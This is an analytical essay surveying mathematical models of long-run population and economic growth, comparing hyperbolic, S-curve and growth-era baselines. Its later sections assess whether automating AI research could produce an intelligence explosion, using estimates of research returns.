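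By 1500, shortly after contact resumed between the hemispheres, Eurasia had ocean-going ships and gunpowder. The Americas had cities and farming but few metal tools, Australians lived mainly by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians had a simpler set of tools than mainland Australians. As Kremer predicted, the regions with larger initial populations had ended up with better technology and denser settlement. Kremer called this hard to reconcile with theories in which technology changes independently of population (quoted in Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic*).

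The comparison supports the claim that more people produce more ideas, but the sample is tiny and the regions differed in other ways. Eurasia had more plants and animals suitable for farming, and its east–west shape may have helped crops spread. Roodman considered using long regional records as independent tests but concluded that the data were too poor. The comparison also provides little information about the exact value of B, which determines whether and when the curve reaches infinity.

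### World output since 10,000 BCE

Later researchers moved from population to economic output, which has kept growing quickly even as births have fallen. In 2001 the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette extrapolated population, economic and financial data to a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years (Heylighen). They wrote that singularities in such equations "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". For population, that change came in the 1960s, long before the date in the equation.

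Roodman complains that papers of this type rarely describe their methods precisely or give standard errors, and his 2020 model is the most careful attempt to do better. His preferred data run from 10,000 BCE, when he puts output at $1.6 billion (four million people at $400 a year each), to 2019, when it was $73.6 trillion, both in 1990 dollars. He left out earlier periods partly because humans may not have had language for much of that time, and ideas would have spread very differently without it.

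Roodman's main innovation was his treatment of chance. Ordinary curve-fitting treats a plague as a temporary departure from the curve, but a plague in 1350 also leaves fewer people to invent things in 1400. Roodman therefore used a stochastic model, in which the growth rate at each moment is the sum of s·y^B, a small constant for decay, and a random shock whose effects carry forward. In repeated runs of the model from 10,000 BCE, output explodes by 3000 BCE in one run and has still not exploded by 5000 CE in others.

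The best-fit value of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from the output of 2019, half of the simulated futures reach infinity by 2047, with a 95% confidence interval of ±16 years for that median. If the equation is correct, the probability that output never explodes is 1 in 10^69. Forecasters should not adopt that number, because it leaves out the chance that the equation is wrong.

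The result also moves around with the choice of data:

| Data used | B | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to 2019 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| 1 million BCE to 2019 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| 1 million BCE to 2019, with yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| 10,000 BCE to 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| 10,000 BCE to 2000, with DeLong's output figures | 0.52 | 2022 |
| Population only, 10,000 BCE to 2019 | about 0.5 | 2175 |

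The date of 2022 has already passed, but the effect of recent history is more worrying for the model. With data ending in 2000, the median date was 31 years away. With another 19 years of data, it was still 28 years away. Von Foerster could point out that his date had stayed the same for a thousand years, but Roodman's moved back by 16 years in two decades, which is about what one would see if output were really growing exponentially.

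The slippage occurs because output has grown more slowly than the hyperbola requires. For a hyperbola with B = 0.55 to reach infinity 28 years after 2019, output must already be growing at about 6.5% a year. But output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing only about 3.7% a year. Starting from that rate with the same B would put the singularity around 2069. So the median of 2047 depends both on growth accelerating and on the economy quickly returning to a curve it had fallen well below.

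Roodman found the same problem by hindcasting, fitting the model only to data before a given date and comparing its simulations with what came next. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile. Since 1990, output has repeatedly been low compared with the simulations. If the model were right, the results would be scattered evenly, without long runs of high or low values. The Industrial Revolution and the recent steadiness of growth therefore both look like more than noise around a smooth curve. The researcher Ben Garfinkel goes further and doubts that figures this old can show smooth acceleration at all.

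### Why steady growth needs an explanation

Roodman takes the infinities seriously partly because the equation is closely related to the standard models that economists teach. In Robert Solow's growth model of the 1950s, people reinvest part of what they produce in machines and skills, but technology improves at a fixed rate that the model doesn't explain. That fixed rate keeps growth steady. If people can also invest in technology, growth is no longer steady.

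Roodman gives the example of an economy that has one unit each of labor, machines, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over the first generation it reinvests enough of this output to add one unit to each input. Doubling the workers, machines and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. In the next generation the economy can add 4 units to each input, which triples them from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36. One generation later the inputs reach 42 and output rises 49-fold to 1,764.

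When Roodman let output affect every input in a more general model, growth almost never settled at a constant positive rate. The economy either grew explosively or shrank. Explosive growth can occur even if ideas become harder to find. In Roodman's illustrative version, a stationary economy is unstable for any φ above −9. He estimates φ at about −3, using data from Bloom and colleagues but treating output, rather than researchers, as the input to research.

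Jones would reply that the number of people available for research is a steady source of growth. Roodman calls this sensible but notes that American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth in income per person hardly changed. That fits poorly with a theory in which population growth sets the pace. But Jones's theory depends more directly on research effort, which grew much faster than the population, so the evidence is not decisive.

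Roodman shows that constant growth is not a neutral assumption, because it requires some input that output does not affect. Whether such an input exists is an empirical question, and for the past sixty years the obvious candidate has been population.

### What broke the population curve

World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by at least half. Women had an average of 4.97 children in 1950–55 and 2.47 in 2015–20. This shift to smaller families as countries grow richer, known as the demographic transition, broke the link from technology to population. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children.

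Economists have several explanations for why parents chose to have fewer children. Oded Galor, whom Roodman cites, argues that advanced technology made education more valuable, so parents invested more in each child and had fewer of them. Heylighen compares the change to the difference between species that have many offspring because their lives are dangerous and species that invest in a few because their lives are safe. In both accounts, technology began to reduce the number of births. An equation in which technology only raises the population can't represent this effect.

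The von Foerster curve would have failed soon anyway, because there is a limit to how fast people can reproduce. Few countries have grown by more than 4% a year without immigration, and the formula required that rate for the whole world by about 2002. Malthus's mechanism also weakens before population growth reaches the limit. Once output grows faster than people can multiply, income per person rises above subsistence, and food no longer determines how many children survive.

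Von Foerster and colleagues expected technology to keep feeding everyone for at least three more generations, and so far the population has not outgrown its food supply. Family size has fallen most of the way to the level they wanted, mostly through parents' own decisions and without the "peoplo-stat" they proposed to control population.

The demographic transition is a serious problem for anyone using history as a baseline. The hyperbolic pattern held for as long as extra output led to extra people, which is the best-understood part of the feedback loop, but extra output then stopped having that effect. Output growth has also not accelerated since about 1960, which is what one would expect if people were the main source of ideas.

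### Whether the feedback survived

Heylighen argues that the feedback behind hyperbolic growth now works through people's abilities rather than their numbers. Smaller families lead to healthier, richer and better-educated people, each of whom can innovate more, and their innovations improve health and education further. Hyperbolic growth in population may therefore have become hyperbolic growth in what he calls "human potential". He admits that this is hard to measure, but says it should show up in technology and productivity.

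Heylighen's main example is the speed of communication. A letter carried on horseback for a month delivered about 0.03 bits per second, a telegraph about 3, and the first links between computers in the 1960s about 300. The fastest optical cables when he wrote carried billions. That is much faster than exponential growth, but the last step compares a single early connection with the largest shared cables. Ordinary modems had reached only about 60,000 bits per second, a 200-fold improvement on the 1960s.

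Overall productivity offers little support for the idea that human potential has fully replaced population as the driver of hyperbolic growth. If it had, growth in income per person should be rising. In the United States, that growth has stayed near 2% a year, even though education has expanded and research effort has grown by about 4% a year. Better education may well have prevented a slowdown, but hyperbolic growth would require a much stronger effect.

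Another reply is that the loop did break, but machines that can do research could restore it. Before the transition, greater wealth led to more people, some of whom had new ideas. Since then, extra wealth has mostly gone into higher living standards and more machines. A tractor can replace farm workers, but it can't invent a better tractor. If machines could do research, extra wealth would again lead to more researchers, and human births would not limit their number. Roodman also regards AI as the most plausible route to another economic explosion, although he thinks the instability could equally lead to collapse, for example if growth used up natural resources.

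*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) shows how suddenly growth could change from exponential to hyperbolic. While human engineers design AI, their ability stays fixed, and AI improves exponentially. Once AI matches the engineers and replaces them, every improvement also improves the designer, so the growth rate rises in proportion to the level of AI and B jumps from 0 to 1. If AI had been doubling every 18 months until then, the modeled level of AI would reach infinity about 2.2 years after the switch.

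Kendiukhov offers the numbers only as an illustration, and notes that the model allows steady exponential growth before machines take over. Sixty years of constant growth therefore cannot refute this form of the hyperbolic argument. Accelerating growth before the Industrial Revolution does little to support it, because that acceleration came from a link between food and births that no longer operates. The result also depends on how much better AI becomes at improving itself. If the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of AI's level, progress still accelerates after machines take over, but it never reaches infinity.

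## The case for S-curves and successive growth eras

Exponential and hyperbolic curves have no ceiling, but the world's population now seems to be approaching one. Two other baselines treat the current growth rate as temporary. In one, growth follows an S-curve and levels off. In the other, history is divided into eras in which growth stays at roughly the same rate for a long time before jumping to a much higher one.

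### Exponentials as young S-curves

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis has argued for the first view more persistently than anyone. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, starts from a law of natural growth: the yearly gain is proportional both to the growth achieved so far and to the growth that remains. A rumor spreads slowly while few people know it, and slowly again once nearly everyone does. The logistic equation expresses this law, and its solution is

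y = K / (1 + e^(−s(t − t₀)))

where t₀ is the midpoint and, as before, K is the ceiling and s the initial growth rate. The exponential that matches the curve's early part is 11% above the S-curve when the S-curve has reached 10% of its ceiling, 15% above at 13% of the ceiling, and 100% above at the midpoint. Modis thinks that nobody could confuse the two curves once they are 15% apart. If so, anything that still looks exponential has at least a sevenfold increase ahead of it.

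Modis also sets an upper limit on future growth. He argues that a technology can't seriously affect society until it has completed about a tenth of its growth. The lowest figure among his examples is for American oil, which had reached 7% of its ceiling when cars finished replacing horses in the early 1930s. The technologies in Kurzweil's forecasts already matter a great deal, so by this argument they have reached at least 7% of their ceilings and can grow by a factor of 14 at most, which is too little for a singularity.

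The upper limit is the weak part. A technology's importance depends on what it does, and there is no obvious reason why it should depend on how close the technology is to some eventual size. Three of Modis's own forecasts underestimated later growth. He expected the number of transistors on a processor to rise less than eightfold from its level at the time. Intel's Poulson chip of 2012 had 3.1 billion, and Apple's M3 Max of 2023 has 92 billion, about 30 times as many. He put the midpoint of growth in American output at 2013, after which the yearly gains should have shrunk, but output grew by more in the next ten years than in the previous ten. He also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to stop for a while at 33% of the population, but well over half now use it.

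Some S-curve forecasts have been accurate too. In the late 1980s, when some forecasters expected AIDS to keep spreading exponentially, Modis fitted an S-curve to American data up to 1988 and predicted that the disease would level off at 2.3% of all deaths. The figures for the next ten years matched the curve until better medicine brought deaths down.

### Why early estimates of a ceiling are unstable

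A logistic curve shows why some of these forecasts fail so badly. Its percentage growth rate is s·(1 − y/K), which falls linearly as y rises and reaches zero at the ceiling, K. An analyst can therefore find K by measuring the growth rate at two levels of y and extending the line through those points to zero growth.

Suppose the true ceiling is 210, and growth is 20% a year when y is 10 and 19% when y is 20. The rate falls by one percentage point every 10 units, so a straight line through the two measurements reaches zero at 210. But if the analyst measures the second rate as 18%, the line reaches zero at 110, and if the analyst measures it as 20%, the line never reaches zero and the estimate has no ceiling. The table compares this case with one where the second measurement is taken later, when y is 120 and the true growth rate is 9%.

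| Level at second measurement | Estimated ceiling if growth is measured 1 point too low | With exact measurement | If measured 1 point too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (well before the midpoint) | 110 | 210 | none |
| 120 (just after the midpoint) | 193 | 210 | 230 |

Real fits use more points but have the same problem. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) reports an extremely wide range of possible ceilings when the data cover only the early and middle parts of a logistic curve. Modis and Alain Debecker ran about 35,000 fits on simulated data for *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, and their rule of thumb applies only if the data cover at least half the curve and are accurate to within 10%. Fits also tend to underestimate the ceiling. *Forecasting* (2020), a large survey of forecasting methods, warns that fitting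 programs often make the curve flatten as early and as low as possible, and advises forecasters to prefer the highest ceiling among the candidate fits.

Even data past the inflection point may not be enough to determine an S-curve's ceiling. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) points out that the inflection point lies at half the ceiling only if the curve is symmetric. The Gompertz curve, which doctors use to model tumor growth, has its inflection point at 37% of its ceiling. Someone who mistook it for a logistic curve would put the ceiling at twice the level of the inflection point instead of 2.7 times.

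Modis's chapter contains an example of this instability. An S-curve fitted to world population from 1900 to 2009 levels off below ten billion. Another, fitted to data from the time of Christ to 2000 at wider intervals, levels off at 1.75 trillion around the year 2700. Modis gives the second ceiling an uncertainty of ±75%, but even the low end of that range is more than 40 times the first ceiling. The range is based on the assumption that one logistic curve describes the whole period, so it doesn't account for the chance that the curve describes only part of it.

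### Waves of AI systems and papers

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, applied S-curves to AI itself. They fitted a sum of three logistic curves to the cumulative number of famous AI systems from 1950 to 2023, with one curve for each wave of enthusiasm in the field's history. The curves have midpoints in 1957, 1993 and 2024, and ceilings of about 15, 63 and 1,665 systems. As a check, they fitted a single curve to the number of AI papers on the preprint site arXiv from 2008 to 2023. Its midpoint also fell in 2024, and its ceiling was about 389,000 papers.

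Jin and colleagues concluded that AI was developing fastest around 2024 and that the present wave will fade around 2035–2040 unless there is a fundamental breakthrough. They therefore consider a singularity unlikely in the foreseeable future. The end dates depend on their convention of treating a wave as finished two standard deviations after its midpoint, when it has reached about 97% of its ceiling.

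The three-wave curve accounts for 99.96% of the variation in the number of systems, against 94.5% for an exponential. But an exponential is a weak comparison, and Jin and colleagues also tried a "log-periodic power law", a formula for growth that accelerates, with oscillations, towards a critical date. Johansen and Sornette, who forecast a singularity in 2052, are known for using this formula. It accounts for 99.95% of the variation. On a standard score that penalizes extra parameters, where lower is better, it gets 168.9 against 168.6 for the three waves, which is effectively a tie. The three-wave curve did clearly better on systems from universities alone, but the main dataset gives little basis for choosing between a curve that levels off and one that other researchers use to predict singularities.

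The ceilings are also doubtful, because the data stop before the curves reach their midpoints. By 2023 the third wave had reached only about 42% of its fitted ceiling, and the curve for papers only 35% of its own. A forecast based on just the first two waves would have been far too low, since their combined ceiling is about 79 systems and the fitted total for 2023 is nearly ten times that.

A more basic problem is that Jin and colleagues counted every system equally, so a famous program from the 1950s adds as much to the total as GPT-4. If companies released half as many systems a year and each was ten times as capable, the curve would flatten while AI progress sped up. Counts of papers also depend on how many researchers there are and how much they are rewarded for publishing. Both counts measure activity in the field, which may well be related to capability, but no one has shown that the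 two reach their inflection points together.

Direct measurements of capability give mixed support at best for S-curves. Ge and colleagues put the inflection point for "base" models, those without additional training in reasoning, just after September 2024, which agrees closely with Jin and colleagues. But METR's measure of task length, which *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reproduces up to May 2026, was still growing exponentially.

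### When a new technology starts a new curve

The standard reply to the S-curve argument is Kurzweil's claim that a new method takes over when the old one reaches its ceiling. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), a study of how firms adopt AI, uses the term "low ceiling bias" for the error of assuming a fixed ceiling when new capabilities can raise it.

In 2012, for example, Modis fitted one S-curve to all the crude oil the United States had ever produced. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) finds an excellent fit, with a midpoint in June 1976, but only for oil extracted by the traditional method. Fracking has since raised total production above its 1970 peak, so the S-curve describes output from the traditional method but not the country's total output.

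Modis answers that a series of S-curves fits inside a larger S-curve that also levels off. Chemists, for example, discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, until none were left. Modis calculates that the life cycles of the smaller curves lengthen until the middle of the large one and then shorten. He therefore takes ever-shorter product life cycles as a sign that a technology is nearly exhausted, whereas Kurzweil takes ever-shorter intervals between inventions as a sign of acceleration.

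Whether successive S-curves add up to exponential growth, a singularity or a plateau depends on how often new technologies arrive and how much each one raises the ceiling. Suppose each raises it tenfold. If one arrives every 20 years, growth is exponential and averages about 12% a year for as long as this continues. If the first takes 20 years, the next 10, the next 5 and so on, the ceiling becomes infinite after 40 years. If instead the improvements shrink, from 10-fold to 3.2-fold to 1.8-fold (each the square root of the one before), the ceiling never exceeds 100 times its starting level.

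A succession of S-curves is thus compatible with every baseline. Choosing between the baselines requires knowing how large the steps are and how quickly they follow each other. The fits by Jin and colleagues weigh against their own conclusion. The second wave's ceiling is 4 times the first's, the third's is 26 times the second's, and the gap between midpoints shrinks from 36 years to 31. Three waves are far too few to extrapolate from, but they show no sign of a larger curve levelling off.

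### The singularity date as a turning point

In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, Korotayev (2018) accepts the hyperbolas described in the previous section, but argues that acceleration turns into a slowdown at the date when they become infinite.

His main data are a list of milestones that Modis compiled and Kurzweil later used, running from the origin of the Milky Way to the internet. Korotayev took the rate of change at each milestone to be one divided by the number of years until the next. The rates closely follow the formula

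milestones per year = 2.05 / (2029 − year)

which means, roughly, that each milestone is half as far from 2029 as the one before it. A separate list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, who used different sources, gives almost the same formula with a date of 2027. That is also the rounded date of von Foerster's population curve. Since population growth began to fall below that curve in the early 1970s, Korotayev expects the pace of change in general to do likewise, and thinks the slowdown has already begun.

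The agreement between the lists is less impressive than it looks. Korotayev had serious doubts about the lists until he saw how well they agreed, but two compilers can share a bias even if they have no sources in common. Like Kurzweil's paradigm shifts, the milestones may crowd together simply because recent events are easier to list, as Modis himself suspects. If a compiler chooses milestones so that each is about half as long ago as the last, they will automatically fit a hyperbola whose singularity falls close to the date of the list. Korotayev mentions that the historian Henry Adams made an early calculation of this kind in 1909, one version of which gave 1921.

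Modis also shows how little the list of milestones constrains forecasts. He fitted two curves to it: an exponential, in which change grows by a constant factor from one milestone to the next, and a curve that peaks and declines. The exponential predicted the next milestone in 2009 and infinitely many more by about 2022, while the second curve predicted the next one in 2033. In 2012 Modis saw no obvious candidate for a new milestone and took this as evidence for the second curve. Someone drawing up the list today might well include the AI breakthroughs that began that year.

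Later work by Korotayev moved the date to the early 22nd century, when the hyperbola in Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev's *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity* (2022) becomes infinite. The 2020 version of the study, *A quantitative analysis of worldwide long-term technology growth*, gives 2106. The 2022 study divides the past 40,000 years into four systems of production, beginning with hunting and gathering. Each system passes through six phases whose relative lengths stay about the same, and the study uses this pattern to estimate when the current system's later phases will come. Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev expect technology to speed up after the 2030s, partly because aging populations will want better medicine, and to slow down by the end of the century.

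In the Technology Networks interview *Have Technological Advances Peaked?*, Korotayev gave the 2106 date a margin of 20–30 years and added that a singularity had "already occurred in 2018". The theory has possible turning points in the 1970s, 2018, the late 2020s and 2106, with a new acceleration due in between, so it's hard to say what evidence would count against it.

The comparison with population is the best part of the argument, since population growth really was hyperbolic and then slowed. But it slowed because parents chose to have fewer children, and there is no clear equivalent for inventions. Korotayev suggests that the universe contains only so much to discover, and that fundamental physics passed its peak in the 1920s and 1930s. Roodman notes that earlier slowdowns each ended in a burst of innovation, though he doesn't think anyone can know whether this one will. The hyperbolic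 formula doesn't predict what happens after growth departs from it.

### Growth in separate eras

The economist Robin Hanson looks at the same long record and sees steps. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he revised in 2000, took 54 estimates of world output over two million years, mostly DeLong's, and fitted them with a few exponentials that take over from each other. To let a transition be sudden or gradual, he combined the old economy x and the new economy y with the formula

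output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a is large, output follows whichever economy is larger, and the growth rate changes abruptly. If a is close to zero, the change is slow. The fitted value is 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which competed with hunting for land and labor, and only 0.094 for industry, which helped farming as well as replacing it. Hanson's preferred fit gives these eras:

| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous era | Doublings during the era |
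|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 224,000 years | | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times | 9.2 by 2000 |

The world economy was actually doubling about every 15 years in 2000. Hanson explains the difference by saying the transition to industry was only about half finished. A simpler version, which adds the economies together, gives industry a doubling time of 15 years, but needs an extra era with a doubling time of 58 years that he found hard to interpret.

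If another era follows and speeds growth up as much as earlier transitions did, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. This range is based on three earlier speed-ups, including the step from animal brains, which doubled in size every 34 million years, to human hunters. The simpler version gives a doubling time of about 0.05 to 4 years. Hanson's first announcement, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), gave one month to four years.

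Hanson suggests that a new kind of growth may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a later article for IEEE Spectrum, he adds that most inventions, including fire, writing and computers, never changed the growth rate of their era. An invention must affect nearly everything to do that. Hanson's candidate is a machine that can replace human labor, since wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries. According to *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, each past transition between growth eras took less time than the old economy needed to double, which today would mean less than about 15 years.

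Under this baseline, the CRNS hypothesis is right nearly all the time but very wrong when an era ends. Anyone living in the middle of an era would see a long run of steady growth, so such a run provides little evidence about when the era will end.

### How much two jumps can predict

Hanson tested the method using only data up to 1900. The simpler version predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and output actually grew 37-fold. His preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth because it put the midpoint of the industrial transition in 2060 instead of 2020. This is a respectable result, but industry was already well established by 1900, so the test shows that the model can forecast growth within an era, which is much easier than forecasting the next era.

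Hanson's preferred formula implies growth of about 5% a year in 2000, rising to 5.5% in 2020, so output should have grown 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but it only doubled. Growth has not approached the 6.3-year doubling time that is the starting point for the forecast of a next era in which output doubles in weeks. If the starting point is 15 years instead, the same speed-ups give doubling times of about three to five weeks.

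A harder test is to imagine an economist in 1700 who knew Hanson's figures for hunting and farming. If the economist had expected the next speed-up to match the last, they would have forecast a doubling time of 3.7 years. That is about four times too fast for the economy of 2000, but far closer than a forecast of no change. The economist would have got the timing badly wrong if they had assumed that farming would last for as many doublings as hunting did, since it would then have dominated until about the year 3200. Timing errors of one or two doublings matter less now because they amount to decades instead of millennia.

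It is also uncertain whether the eras exist. Hanson's curves fit the data with an average error of under 2%, compared with 10% for a hyperbola, but they have more adjustable parameters. A comment on Garfinkel's *Does economic history point toward a singularity* criticizes researchers in this area, including Hanson, for rarely testing the quality of their fits systematically. *A note on historical economic growth* observes that the modern speed-up could be a new mode of growth or the latest part of a continuous acceleration.

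Even if the eras are real, the sample is tiny. Hanson treats each speed-up as a random draw from the same distribution. If that is right, the next speed-up has only a one in two chance of falling between the smallest and largest of three earlier ones, or one in three if we use just the two jumps in human history. The range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks looks precise because it is based on so few numbers.

The chance of another jump depends heavily on whether one measures time in years or in doublings of output. Hanson's record contains two jumps in two million years, or about one chance in 10,000 per century. Output doubled about 26 times over that period, which gives one jump per 13 doublings. Since the economy now doubles every 15 to 19 years, a constant chance per doubling gives a probability of more than a third for another jump in the next hundred years. If new kinds of growth become possible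 only when the economy is large enough, as Hanson suggests, doublings are the better measure, but two jumps are too few to establish how large it must be.

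## The case that AI research will break the current rate

Hanson suggests that a machine that can replace human labor could start a new era of growth. Such a machine would matter most if it could replace researchers, because human births would then no longer limit research effort. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, think automating AI research could compress years of AI progress into months or less. Their coauthors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. They focus on software because a company can use better software for research almost immediately, while better chips usually require years of construction and manufacturing.

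### From Good's argument to equations

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic version of the argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, it could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

The word "unquestionably" is too strong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that ideas may get harder to find as the machines improve. Suppose a machine designs a successor that is 10% better, that successor designs one that is 5% better, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine improves on its designer, as Good expected, but none is more than about 21% better than the first.

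The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff modeled the feedback mathematically in 1985, as Ord describes. In the model, if computing speed doubles every two years and computers take over the research behind it, each doubling would halve the time the next one takes, and speed would become infinite after four years.

The roboticist Hans Moravec worked on similar equations in a 1999 exchange with Vinge and Kurzweil. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers and V the power of those computers. Moravec assumed that each advance in knowledge multiplies computing power, so that V = e^W. If people add to W at a steady pace, V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do the research, W grows in proportion to V, which in suitable units gives

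dV/dt = V·dW/dt = V²

This is the general growth equation with B = 1, so it reaches infinity in finite time. Kurzweil instead made V proportional to W, which gives B = 0 and ordinary exponential growth. He got faster than exponential growth only when he also assumed that spending on computing grew exponentially, and even then V stayed finite at every date. Both agreed that computers would speed up research on computers, but Moravec assumed that a new idea multiplies computing power, while Kurzweil assumed that it adds to it.

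### When the feedback accelerates

Most recent work starts from Jones's growth model, which allows for ideas getting harder to find. Let A be the quality of AI software and R the research effort that goes into improving it. Leaving out a constant,

dA/dt = A^(1−β)·R^λ

The growth rate is R^λ/A^β. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help when they work at the same time. Doubling their number doubles the pace of progress if λ is 1, but has a smaller effect if λ is lower, because they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β, which is 1 − φ in the notation used earlier, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

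Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If A measures how much AI work each chip can do, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers that the chips can run, and R is proportional to A. There could be a lot of them. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's models. Replacing R with A gives

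dA/dt = A^(1+λ−β)

B is therefore λ − β. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, stays at a constant percentage if they are equal, and slows down if λ is smaller. Researchers usually write the condition for acceleration as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research, or the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. For comparison, r is 0.38 for the American economy, and the history of Moore's law implies an r of nearly 5.

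The table shows how long it would take software to improve if its quality were doubling every 4.5 months when AI took over the research. The column for r = 1.39 uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which Chan and colleagues averaged from estimates for three fields of AI. The column for r = 0.7 uses λ = 0.7 and β = 1.

| Improvement in software | r = 1.39 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
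| 8-fold | 11 months | 13.5 months | 17 months |
| 64-fold | 15 months | 27 months | 48 months |
| 512-fold | 17 months | 40.5 months | 107 months |

With r = 1, AI researchers only maintain the current rate. With r = 1.39, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so what would have taken a year at the initial pace takes about five weeks. The formula reaches infinity after 19 months. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 23% longer than the one before, and after nine years the growth rate is less than a sixth of its initial value.

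The value of r determines whether growth accelerates, but the difference between λ and β determines how quickly. An r of 1.39 could also come from λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, in which case a tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months instead of 17. The 17-month figure relies on an average λ of 1.40, which is suspiciously high because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. In Jones's model, λ is normally no higher than 1.

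### How well anyone knows r

Those averages are based on estimates from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in a field, and compared the growth in that number with estimates of how quickly the field's software had become more efficient. Their central estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% range for language models is 1.07 to 3.21. The ranges for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so r could easily be below 1 there.

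*GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, reports that earlier work by Ege Erdil and colleagues found returns of about 1.25 across several kinds of software, including computer chess. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the same evidence inconclusive but still recommends preparing for hyperbolic growth.

Counting papers is a crude way to measure effort. Ho and Whitfill note that language models rely on "residual connections", an idea heavily inspired by work in computer vision, so a count of language papers misses some of the research that improved language models. They also had only an average rate of software progress for each field, so they had to assume the rate was constant.

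They therefore tried a second method, using data on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Its spending on computing power, or "compute", grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold. With compute weighted at two thirds, roughly its share of research spending, total research input grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year, which implies an r of about 0.96. Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimated that efficiency and research input both triple every year at leading AI companies, which gives an r of 1.

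So the estimates based on papers suggest acceleration, while those based on companies put r almost exactly at the threshold. Both sets of estimates could be too high or too low. Companies also benefit from academic research, which has probably grown more slowly than their own, so counting it would raise r. But Chan and colleagues warn that software and compute improved together, and that some software advances help only with a lot of compute. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps much more in large training runs than in small ones. If compute had stayed fixed, r would have looked lower.

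The figures for companies also show how much the current rate in AI depends on growing inputs, much as 2% economic growth depends on an ever larger research effort. If r is 1, software efficiency triples each year only because research input also triples. Companies can't triple their staff every year for long. Automated researchers might then supply the extra input, in which case automating research would preserve the current rate instead of breaking it.

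### Harder ideas and slower intelligence

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but disputes that self-improving AI will then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that physical limits, the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, bottlenecks and the slow growth of intelligence all count against it.

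Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI doesn't help, because the difficulty comes from the problem, not from whoever works on it. Even a slow decline in research productivity would add up to a very large one over many rounds of self-improvement.

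Defenders of the singularity hypothesis reply that their models already account for research getting harder, and that each advance also adds more AI researchers. If r is above 1, the number of AI researchers grows quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty, and that advantage also compounds over many rounds. This is a good reply as long as r stays above 1, but Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, and nobody knows how far away those limits are.

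Thorstad makes a related point against the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued that a small increase in ability can lead to a large improvement in what one designs. Chalmers compared Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who would have invented nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the start of computing, when the easiest ideas were still available. Similarly, a measurement of r in today's AI industry is weak evidence of what r will be after software has improved a thousandfold.

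Thorstad's objection about intelligence starts from a survey of chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil reservoir modeling. In each, exponential growth in computing power had produced only linear gains in performance. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, yet hardly anyone would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

Part of the answer is that some of these measures, such as Elo ratings in chess, are logarithmic. But the feedback loop doesn't need each AI to become more intelligent, because more efficient software also lets a company run more copies. Copies of an excellent researcher could work on many problems in parallel, as new hires would. Critics answer that the copies would share blind spots, and that running the same chatbot five times doesn't produce ideas five times as good.

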